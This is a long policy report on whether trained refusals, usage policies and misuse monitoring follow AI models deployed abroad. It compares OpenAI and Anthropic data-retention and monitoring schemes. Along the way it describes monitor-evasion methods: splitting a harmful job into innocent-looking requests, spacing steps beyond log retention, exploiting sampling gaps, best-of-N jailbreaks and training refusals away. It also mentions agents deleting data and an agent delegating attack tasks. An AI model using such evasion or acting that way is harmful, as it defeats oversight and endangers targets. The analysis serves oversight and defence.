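# How developers' usage policies and safety behaviour travel with AI models deployed abroad

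## What goes abroad with an AI model: trained behaviour, terms of use and monitoring

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code in response to a request. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and people in nearly every country use them. Some users connect over the internet to a model running on its developer's computers. Others use a copy hosted in a data centre in their own country, or download the model and run it on their own hardware.

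Developers try to prevent harmful use of their models in three ways. They train the model to decline certain requests, and these *trained refusals* are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. They write a *usage policy*, a set of rules on what customers may use the model for. They, or a company that hosts the model for them, also carry out *misuse monitoring*, in which software and people check prompts (what users type) and outputs for customers who break the policy. A model deployed abroad may not come with all three, because refusals are part of the model file, the policy is a legal document, and monitoring is ongoing work that requires access to the machines running the model. Anyone examining a deployment abroad can therefore ask which of the three came with the model, who could change or remove them, and how outsiders would find out.

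### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In the process, the model learns chemistry, programming and much else that could help someone do harm. At this stage, it does not consistently refuse requests. It learns to refuse in post-training, the further training that turns it into a usable assistant.

Developers train safety behaviour into a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those they rated well, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human approval a flawed stand-in for good behaviour, because raters make mistakes and sometimes reward flattery. Developers also use adversarial training,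 in which testers write "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round the refusals) and the developer trains the model to handle them. This requires examples of each failure, so developers are always fixing weaknesses that attackers have already found.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out what the company's models should refuse, partly by ranking instructions. At the top are "root" rules that no customer can override, most of them prohibitions. Below them come rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of ordinary users, and finally defaults that anyone can change. OpenAI also promises that certain red lines, including those on mass surveillance and biological weapons, apply to all deployments of its models. The document describes how the models are meant to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to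 the Model Spec* (2026) gives reasons why they fall short: training lags behind revisions to the document, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in unfamiliar situations. A user abroad therefore benefits from a written rule only to the extent that training has built it into the model's weights or OpenAI enforces it.

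*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, relays the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper", suppressing a model's abilities without erasing them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of what happens when that suppression is removed. Three fairly small models were trained further on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which they overwhelmingly complied. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models had kept the information that marks a request as harmful, but it no longer led them to refuse.

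Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that there is less to suppress. The same survey cites 6.9-billion-parameter models that resisted 10,000 steps of malicious retraining on biological-threat text. Bengio and colleagues put filtering at ten times the effectiveness of defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. It doesn't help if the model can look up the missing facts with a search tool. Filtering still matters for a model that will leave its developer's control, because someone with a few hundred examples can undo a trained behaviour but would have to teach a missing subject from scratch.

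### The usage policy is a contract

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the user and the company that makes the Claude models, and they include its usage policy. The *Usage Policy* formally covers people who use Anthropic's own apps, businesses that build on its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to the model), customers who buy through cloud companies or authorised resellers, and the end users of any product that uses Claude. Some of its rules depend on where the user is, since it forbids breaking the laws of the user's own jurisdiction and bars access from regions that Anthropic does not support.

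Governments can get different terms from other customers. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require the company's approval for national security, intelligence and police work, and allow it to grant exceptions to other rules for a particular partner and use. Two customers in the same country can therefore run the same model under different rules, and the public policy does not show which rules a given ministry has accepted.

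For a model that anyone can download, the terms are set out in a licence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but a licensor whose model is already on someone else's machine has to rely on persuasion or the courts. A model's abilities can also travel without any of its terms if a rival trains a new model on its outputs. OpenAI's policy forbids this for its own models, partly because the abilities may transfer without the safeguards.

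### Monitoring needs somewhere to stand

Monitoring starts during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each a separate model that looks for one type of violation. When a classifier finds signs of a violation such as malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Later, software summarises each exchange and examines the summaries for a whole account, which can expose an automated propaganda operation whose individual requests all look innocent. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material), user reports and human review. Either company can warn users or close their accounts, and users can appeal.

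Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). Using Claude from an unsupported region is one of the grounds for enforcement, so the number of bans does not measure the number of harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one it links to Russian state espionage. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) highlights surveillance cases tied to governments in Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to create a system that gathers data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic could detect this because the requests ran on a service it could monitor,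 but neither Claude's training nor the real-time checks had stopped Claude from helping to build the system. Anthropic's report describes its cases as notable rather than typical, and it can include only misuse that somebody detected. One group of criminals worked for about three weeks through a stolen API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer, so their requests arrived under somebody else's name.

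### The routes by which a model reaches a foreign user

What the developer can watch depends on how the model gets to the user. The table sets out the usual arrangements; individual contracts vary.

| Route | Who runs the computers | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer, within its data-retention terms | The developer; customers can fine-tune (train further) where it offers this |
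| Cloud partner | The cloud company, or the developer on the cloud company's machines | Whichever company does the monitoring | The developer, by supplying new versions |
| In-region hosting | The vendor or a local operator, inside the customer's country or region | Depends on the operator and on who holds the encryption keys | The vendor; the customer can adapt it with the vendor's tools |
| Air-gapped installation, with no link to the vendor or the internet | The customer or local staff with security clearance | The customer | The vendor, through updates that someone carries in; the customer, if contract and packaging allow |
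| Unauthorised reseller | The developer runs the model, the reseller runs a relay | Both, though the developer sees the reseller's account | The developer; the reseller can rewrite requests or pass off another model |
| Downloaded weights | The user, or a host the user picks | The user and that host | The user, without limit |

The cloud route is the least uniform. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. Model developers cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon runs automated abuse detection itself. For certain models, it keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose and does not share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

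Who reviews flagged prompts on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers choose between Azure's machines and Anthropic's own, and Anthropic operates the service on both. Anthropic's safeguards can flag content for its staff to review, so customer data can leave Azure in exceptional cases, as InfoQ (2026) reported in July. InfoQ also found that Azure had no European processing zone for Claude at the time, and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Microsoft for that reason. Microsoft itself checks for misuse of the models it sells directly, and customers with a managed account may apply to have that monitoring modified.

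The term "in-region hosting" is similarly ambiguous. A vendor may promise *data residency* (storing customer data in a chosen place) without promising *in-region processing* (running the model there too). Neither promise specifies who does the monitoring.

Reselling access to a model without permission breaks the developer's terms. Anthropic forbids services that relay requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the product, and OpenAI bars its business customers from trading API keys. A model accessed through such a relay keeps its trained refusals, but the developer knows much less about who is asking.

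### What "sovereign" AI means, and what vendors sell

Much of the demand for in-region and air-gapped hosting comes from governments that worry about depending on foreign suppliers, and vendors respond with products they call "sovereign". The word has no settled meaning. Some use it to mean self-sufficiency in building AI, which *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls practically impossible. Others mean more control over parts of the supply chain and confidence that access will continue. The brief, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI while remaining entangled with others.

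The products differ as much as the definitions. The chip company Nvidia sells "AI factories", which are ready-designed data centres for AI work. The Stanford team found them in 25 countries as of June 2026. Nvidia also supplies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and countries can adapt these using local data. OpenAI sells access to its models. The team counted 18 projects under its OpenAI for Countries programme, some with local data centres and some purely educational. Partner countries can adapt ChatGPT to their language and needs but cannot inspect or alter the underlying model.

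Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds with varying degrees of separation from the parent company. In the mildest version, the American company still runs everything but adds technical controls, such as Microsoft's option for customers to keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. In a stronger version, a local firm runs the cloud, with the aim of putting the data beyond the reach of American legal demands. In France, for example, the French group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. The most isolated version is air-gapped and serves mainly defence and intelligence customers, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the isolation is.

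The brief found that smaller vendors, too, use "sovereign" more to describe where a system runs and whose law covers it than where its components come from. The institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's four writers consults for Google. The brief still concludes that these products often rearrange a country's dependence instead of ending it.

Deciding where a model runs and which country's laws apply does not address misuse. Encrypting stored data so that Microsoft cannot read it protects a ministry from foreign investigators, but it may also keep out the people who would look for abuse. A developer's usage policy can also be part of the dependence that customers want to escape. According to the brief, Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for certain purposes strengthened the case of smaller companies that promise customers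 full control.

### One request by two routes

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid officials from using their models to write software that combines phone records with social media posts and builds files on critics of the government.

If the official goes through the developer's API, the developer can first refuse customers from unsupported regions or close an account that looks fraudulent. If the official uses another company's product with the model inside, that company can screen the request as well. Anthropic advises such businesses to keep an ID with each call so that they can trace violations. Next, a classifier can check the prompt and block it or steer the answer. The model may refuse, and if it does not, a classifier can still catch the output. If the official splits the job into harmless-looking pieces, a well-known way to get around refusals, a later review of the whole account may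 reveal the pattern, and a human investigator can then shut the account down. The official may open another account, which gives the developer another chance to notice.

In an early test reported by MediaPost, most of the protection against jailbreaks came from classifiers outside the model's weights. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers added. The model is long out of date and every prompt was a deliberate attack, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to how often a current model refuses plain requests.

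When a ministry abroad downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the model's trained refusals are the only check that comes with it. The website hosting the file could have removed it or required users to accept a licence before downloading, though copies tend to exist elsewhere. The refusals may be enough to stop a casual user, since many people lack the skill or motive to remove them. A ministry with a technician can train them away or find a copy that has already had them removed. A classifier will screen requests only if the ministry installs one. The developer receives no logs and has no account to close. If the licence forbids the use, the developer must first learn of it from a leak or a journalist and then pursue a foreign government, and even winning in court would not bring back the weights.

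## OpenAI's regional data storage and its abuse logs

A developer needs a record of requests to spot a suspicious pattern across weeks of use. OpenAI keeps one by default for API customers. However, a customer abroad that wants its data stored in its own country normally has to switch to an arrangement that leaves prompts and answers out of that record. Customers usually want local storage for legal reasons, but it also leaves OpenAI's staff with less to check for misuse.

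### What the logs contain

In its guide to API data controls, OpenAI distinguishes *abuse monitoring logs* from *application state*. Application state is the data a feature must save to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the customer may want to continue. OpenAI uses the abuse logs to enforce its usage policy. They may hold prompts and responses, which OpenAI calls customer content, and metadata derived from them, such as the output of a safety classifier. Almost every API feature generates these logs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

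Two controls remove customer content from the abuse logs. *Modified Abuse Monitoring* does this across the whole API without affecting any features. *Zero data retention* removes the same content and also stops the main text interfaces from saving exchanges for the customer's later use. The two are equivalent for misuse review, since neither normally leaves any prompts or answers for a person to read afterwards.

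Zero data retention still allows OpenAI to keep some data, though not as a log for investigators. Some features, including file storage and fine-tuning, can keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations on the machines running the model for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests.

### The condition attached to foreign regions

OpenAI began offering storage in Europe in February 2025 and added nine more countries, including the United States, that October, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). API customers pick a region for each project. Before a customer can use a region outside the United States, OpenAI requires them to get approval for abuse-monitoring controls and sign a "Modified Retention amendment". In eight of the nine regions outside the United States, only Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data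 retention qualify as controls.

If a company in Tokyo wants its prompts stored in Japan, OpenAI therefore normally keeps none of them for review. A company in Ohio that chooses American storage can stay on the default logs, and so can a start-up in Nairobi that uses the API without requesting a region. OpenAI loses visibility mainly into organisations that care where their data is stored, which tend to be ministries, banks, hospitals and large companies.

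The condition makes sense because an abuse log is a second copy of the customer's prompts, and a promise to store data in Japan would mean little if that copy were kept in the United States for a month. But OpenAI could in principle keep the logs in the region and have staff review them under local rules, and its European terms partly provide for this.

European customers can also qualify for regional storage under two other arrangements, which OpenAI uses when it withdraws a customer's exemption for particular models. Under *Private Retention*, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and people read them only if the law requires it. Under *Safety Retention*, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. European storage therefore does not rule out human review. OpenAI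 lists neither arrangement as sufficient for the other eight foreign regions, so it is unclear whether a Singaporean customer, for example, would keep local storage if OpenAI withdrew its exemption.

These conditions apply to the API. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, has a separate data residency scheme. Under it, OpenAI stores conversations in the chosen region so that users can return to them.

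### Where the model runs

A customer that chooses a region gets local storage, but only three regions also offer local processing.

| Region | Stores customer content | Runs models there | Control required for the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | None |
| Europe (European Economic Area and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Modified Abuse Monitoring, zero data retention, Private Retention or Safety Retention |
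| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for three text models | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, plus a separate approval |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |

In the seven countries in the last row, OpenAI may process requests elsewhere and temporarily store their content there. A British hospital that chooses British storage could still send patient notes to another country each time a doctor asks a question. These customers give up the default abuse logs without getting local processing.

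Some data leaves the region even when the model runs there. OpenAI's data residency commitment covers customer content but not account details, billing records or usage statistics. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the promise of local processing to work done on the graphics chips that run the model. Other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF or routing a request, may happen abroad.

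### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the only place outside the United States and Europe where OpenAI offers local processing, and the only region for which it requires additional approval. The company gives no criteria for this approval in its guide and refers applicants to its sales team.

Local processing started in the UAE in August 2026 with a single model, GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. That model dated from December 2025, and the newer GPT-5.6 family was not available. OpenAI confirmed at the time that the limit applied to both the API and ChatGPT. By the end of October, local ChatGPT customers could use GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. A month later they could use the whole GPT-5.6 family but still lacked some features, such as agents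 that a team can share.

OpenAI has moved more slowly with the API. In late November, it listed three models for processing in the Emirates: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Its newest general models by then were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer there who wants a newer model has to let requests leave the country. Even then, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra are unavailable, because OpenAI restricts regional storage for them to the United States and Europe.

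This lag affects safety in two ways. An older model is generally less capable, so it is less useful to a wrongdoer. It also keeps the refusal behaviour it was trained with, so what OpenAI has since learned about resisting jailbreaks helps only if the company updates the model or catches the attempt with a separate classifier.

Many of the likely customers are close to the state. When OpenAI introduced storage in the Emirates, using Microsoft's data centres, Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* named the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 among organisations already using OpenAI's technology. OpenAI has since signed agreements covering government services, energy and investment in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that funds from the region were reportedly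 discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in approving customers whose prompts it will then not keep. None of this reporting suggests that it has approved anyone improperly, but outsiders have little means of checking.

### What OpenAI can still do without the content

Regional data storage does not affect trained refusals, because they are in the weights and OpenAI still controls the model. Classifiers also continue to check each request. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI says it sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels. If those requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

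OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for models that the company rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks. Any customer can temporarily lose access after too much suspicious activity. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Blocking is a reasonable substitute for reviewing exchanges that nobody can read afterwards, though OpenAI accepts that its checks will sometimes catch legitimate security work.

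OpenAI can also keep metadata, such as a classifier's verdict on a request, after discarding the request itself, so it can count how often an account's requests are flagged. Customers can make this count more precise by attaching a *safety identifier*, a coded label for each end user, which also lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends these labels but does not require them, and it relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

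A separate system checks for AI agents that stray from their users' instructions, for example by deleting data. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it also covers requests with zero data retention, but the alert a customer receives may give no reason. The system helps customers whose agents go wrong, but is much less useful against customers who give harmful instructions.

The exemption does not cover child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for it and keeps any flagged image for manual review, whatever controls the customer has, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material. Its systems can therefore keep what a classifier flags while discarding almost everything else. Safety Retention applies the same approach to other severe risks, but OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. A customer deliberately misusing the models would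 then learn that its flagged requests were about to become readable, and could stop or switch providers.

The remaining safeguard is the customer, because organisations with either control are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. This is sensible if the customer is a software company with thousands of users, since it knows them better than OpenAI does and can keep its own records. But if a security ministry is misusing the model for its own project, the people responsible for detecting the misuse are the ones running the project.

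### The legal case for residency

Default logging is hard for many organisations to reconcile with the law. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for handling personal data and forbids keeping it longer than necessary. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model would have to justify letting a supplier hold them for a month, and perhaps letting the supplier's staff read them, to enforce the supplier's own policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls provider retention awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

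Customers often have no right to share the information because they owe confidentiality to others, as a law firm does to its clients and a bank does to its account holders. Microsoft offers a similar control on its own OpenAI service, partly for customers who conclude that they "don't have the right" to let Microsoft store their prompts and have people review them.

Rules on keeping data in the country are spreading across government, health care and finance in the Emirates, tbreak reported. Storing data locally may not be enough to satisfy them. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* argues that local processing matters more to these sectors, which need to know that their data isn't processed abroad. Monitoring for misuse can also break the rules if it sends data out of the country. On Microsoft Q&A (2025), a customer planning a deployment in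 the Emirates asked whether abuse detection or logging would do this and, if so, whether it would send full prompts, samples or only metadata. The customer described the answer as critical to going ahead.

Hackers can also steal logs, employees can misuse them and courts can demand them. The 30-day limit offers incomplete protection because OpenAI keeps data longer when the law requires it. Local storage doesn't fully solve the problem either if an American company can still access the data. American authorities may be able to compel the company to hand over what it has stored, but not prompts it has already discarded. A foreign government drafting a budget or a negotiating position therefore has a serious reason to want zero data retention, even if it fully trusts OpenAI's reviewers.

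Safety can also be an argument for offering OpenAI's service without storing prompts. A ministry that cannot lawfully use the service may instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, and that model would have fewer safeguards than OpenAI's service has even without stored prompts.

### What a check on one request misses

The safety systems that OpenAI has traditionally used with zero data retention check each interaction separately. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), this can miss users who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

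Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might routinely ask either question. Together they may suggest that someone is preparing an attack, but a classifier that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect them.

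Counting flagged requests closes part of this gap. If a user tries twenty versions of a forbidden request and a classifier flags most of them, OpenAI can act on the total without having the text. The count does not help with a user whose requests are never flagged. An official building software to compile files on government critics could ask for a program that reads phone records, then one that matches names across two databases, and finally a report template. Each of these is a common office programming task. The automated blocks that OpenAI describes in most detail concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a surveillance project built this way.

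Houze's example is hypothetical, and OpenAI gave no figures with it, so the amount of undetected misuse is unknown. The company does treat low visibility as a risk. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*, it has warned that its more permissive cybersecurity models may have extra limits for customers with zero data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, these customers must now set up Private Safety Processing, an automated check that examines related requests together without showing their content to OpenAI's staff.

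## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and monitoring with customer-held data

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required that every prompt and answer for both models be stored for 30 days. Fable 5 went on general sale. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, was available only to approved partners. Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had bought Claude on the promise of zero data retention, meaning that nobody would store what they typed.

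The rule covers what Anthropic calls Covered Models, whose abilities are a large step up from earlier generations and would create more risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by late November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. A customer that objects can stay on an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, under its existing terms. Anthropic wrote that these policies "follow the model", so they apply on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own service.

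### What a sequence of requests can reveal

Suppose a gang steals the Claude login of a hospital's IT supplier and sends four requests over two weeks. It first asks what an error page indicates about the hospital's remote-access software, then asks for a friendly email telling staff that the password-reset page has moved. Next it asks for a script that gathers every document edited in the past year into one compressed file. Finally, it asks for a firm letter to the hospital's finance director that sets a deadline for payment. An IT supplier could have an honest reason for any one of these requests, but together they suggest data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand money not to publish them.

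A classifier that checks the letter cannot connect it with the script if the provider deletes each exchange immediately. Keeping the text lets software search for links, such as the hospital's name in all four requests, and compare accounts in case the gang sent each request through a different stolen login.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as examples best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and long campaigns of espionage or extortion. The campaigns are a stronger reason to keep text, because a count of flagged requests would often reveal best-of-N jailbreaking, but the gang's four requests might never trigger a flag.

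There is some evidence that such campaigns happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic has also seen criminals use credentials stolen from its business customers. The company has not shown how many of these cases it would have missed without a month of stored text.

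Anthropic has also not explained why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker could wait five weeks between steps, and by then the provider would have deleted its records of the earlier steps unless they had already been flagged.

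Even with all the text, software can only flag a sequence of exchanges as suspicious. The hospital might have hired a security firm to test its defences, and the firm's requests would look much like the gang's. Somebody has to read the exchanges and perhaps ask the hospital. Under the June rule, that person worked for Anthropic, which limited access to a small group of approved reviewers. They could normally open a conversation only after an automated system had flagged it. A log they could not alter recorded each time they did so, but many customers considered these limits insufficient.

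### Amazon's customers and the security boundary

The sharpest objections came from customers of Amazon's Bedrock service. With every earlier Claude model, their prompts had stayed inside AWS's security boundary, which had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that to use Fable 5, customers had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share. It sent their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, where they were kept for 30 days and staff could review them. AWS told customers in its launch post that their data would leave its boundary.

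This created legal work even for customers who trusted Anthropic. A company that lets a new supplier handle personal data may have to amend contracts, update its list of suppliers and reconsider its legal basis for each use. American hospitals need a signed agreement with any company that handles patient records for them. Many had one with Amazon that covered Bedrock, and it was unclear whether they now needed another with Anthropic.

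The cloud security researcher Chris Farris raised a further worry for European customers, that American authorities could demand their stored prompts from Anthropic under the US CLOUD Act. Amazon is American too, but under zero data retention it had no stored prompts to hand over. One German user wrote on Reddit that the change would be a "deal breaker" for their company.

Farris and others also criticised the launch. AWS introduced the setting alongside the models, without warning customers' security teams. The change appeared in a different activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so security software monitoring the usual log would miss it. Administrators could block the setting across a whole organisation, but AWS had put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation.

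InfoQ's evidence of customer anger consists mostly of one researcher's critique and some Reddit comments, but Anthropic has since acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

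The original arrangement lasted three days, because on 12 June a US export order led Anthropic to ask AWS to withdraw both models. Amazon has since changed where the data goes. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the old setting still exists but no longer sends anything to model developers. Customers now use the aws_review setting, under which AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. Google also keeps the data within its own cloud.

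Anthropic therefore sets a monitoring rule that other companies enforce. It also decides which Bedrock customers can have zero data retention for Claude, although it doesn't see their prompts. AWS's guide does not explain what Amazon tells Anthropic when Amazon's reviewers find misuse. If the gang in the hospital example sent two requests through Amazon and two through Google, each company would have half the sequence, and Anthropic might have none of it.

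A log kept inside Amazon's cloud may still be stored outside the customer's country. If the customer allows it, Bedrock can process a request in another region, and AWS then stores the retained text there. A ministry that must keep its records in its own country would have to turn off cross-region processing.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some misuse is visible only across several interactions, and its answer was Private Safety Processing.

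OpenAI's announcement outlines the process, and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the American consultancy Convective, adds details from the implementation guide. The customer first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. OpenAI's classifiers then check each request as usual. If a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them in the customer's storage for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, but no copy.

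Automated software can then examine related records together. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot open the records with its key alone. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, appeal, and choose to show OpenAI the relevant exchanges.

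The sampling rule could be a weakness. In the hospital example, each of the four requests looks innocent, so the classifiers might refer none of them and the system would depend on sampling. If it selected one request in ten at random, the chance of saving all four would be one in 10,000, and the chance of saving at least two would be about 5%. A campaign of 200 requests would leave about 20 records to compare. Convective does not give the real rate, and OpenAI may choose its samples more cleverly, but the system is likely to work better against long campaigns than short ones.

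OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September. By late November, it listed the system among its data controls and referred customers to a technical white paper, which it had promised for September. It also listed a version for Private Retention, in which OpenAI itself stores the encrypted content.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system for customer-held data on 1 September, about three weeks after the risk report. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their preferences may not be typical.

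Under this system, the customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated software reads a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, which Anthropic says include attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and evidence of stolen credentials. Anthropic has not said how long the window is.

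When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The customer's security team can collect this from its storage or feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations. The customer's own staff investigate, which customers had asked for because those staff already have permission to see legally privileged or commercially sensitive material.

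On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. This solves the problem that Bedrock's customers had in June. It helps less if a government wants to avoid American suppliers altogether, because the available storage belongs to Amazon or Google, even if the customer holds the encryption keys.

The system entered public beta in late November, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Organisations apply for access through a form, and approval is not guaranteed. In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers ordinary zero data retention with Fable for their internal applications. Under that arrangement, each request is checked separately, so some customers could use Anthropic's most capable generally available models without the cross-request monitoring that the company had called essential.

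The four arrangements differ mainly in who can see the evidence:

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | Whose staff can read them | Who receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers, normally after a flag | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule on Bedrock, current version | AWS | AWS's reviewers | AWS |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer, for referred and sampled exchanges | The customer's; OpenAI's if the customer shares them | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
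| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's | The customer |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that Anthropic's original rule reflected its wish for enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case while OpenAI held the alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards goes further than OpenAI's system in one respect, because Anthropic describes the alert as going to the customer too.

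### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both systems suit a customer that wants to stop misuse. A bank wants to know if its login has been stolen, and a company wants to know if it has a rogue employee or an AI agent that breaks into a database. The bank can also investigate better than Anthropic can, because it knows which employee had the login and whether they were on holiday. The companies and their customers emphasise these cases.

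Suppose an interior ministry uses the model to break into opposition politicians' phones on its minister's orders. The ministry splits the work into small programming tasks, but the monitoring software detects the pattern. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the Safety Case goes to the ministry's own security team, which may already know about the project and has no reason to tell Anthropic.

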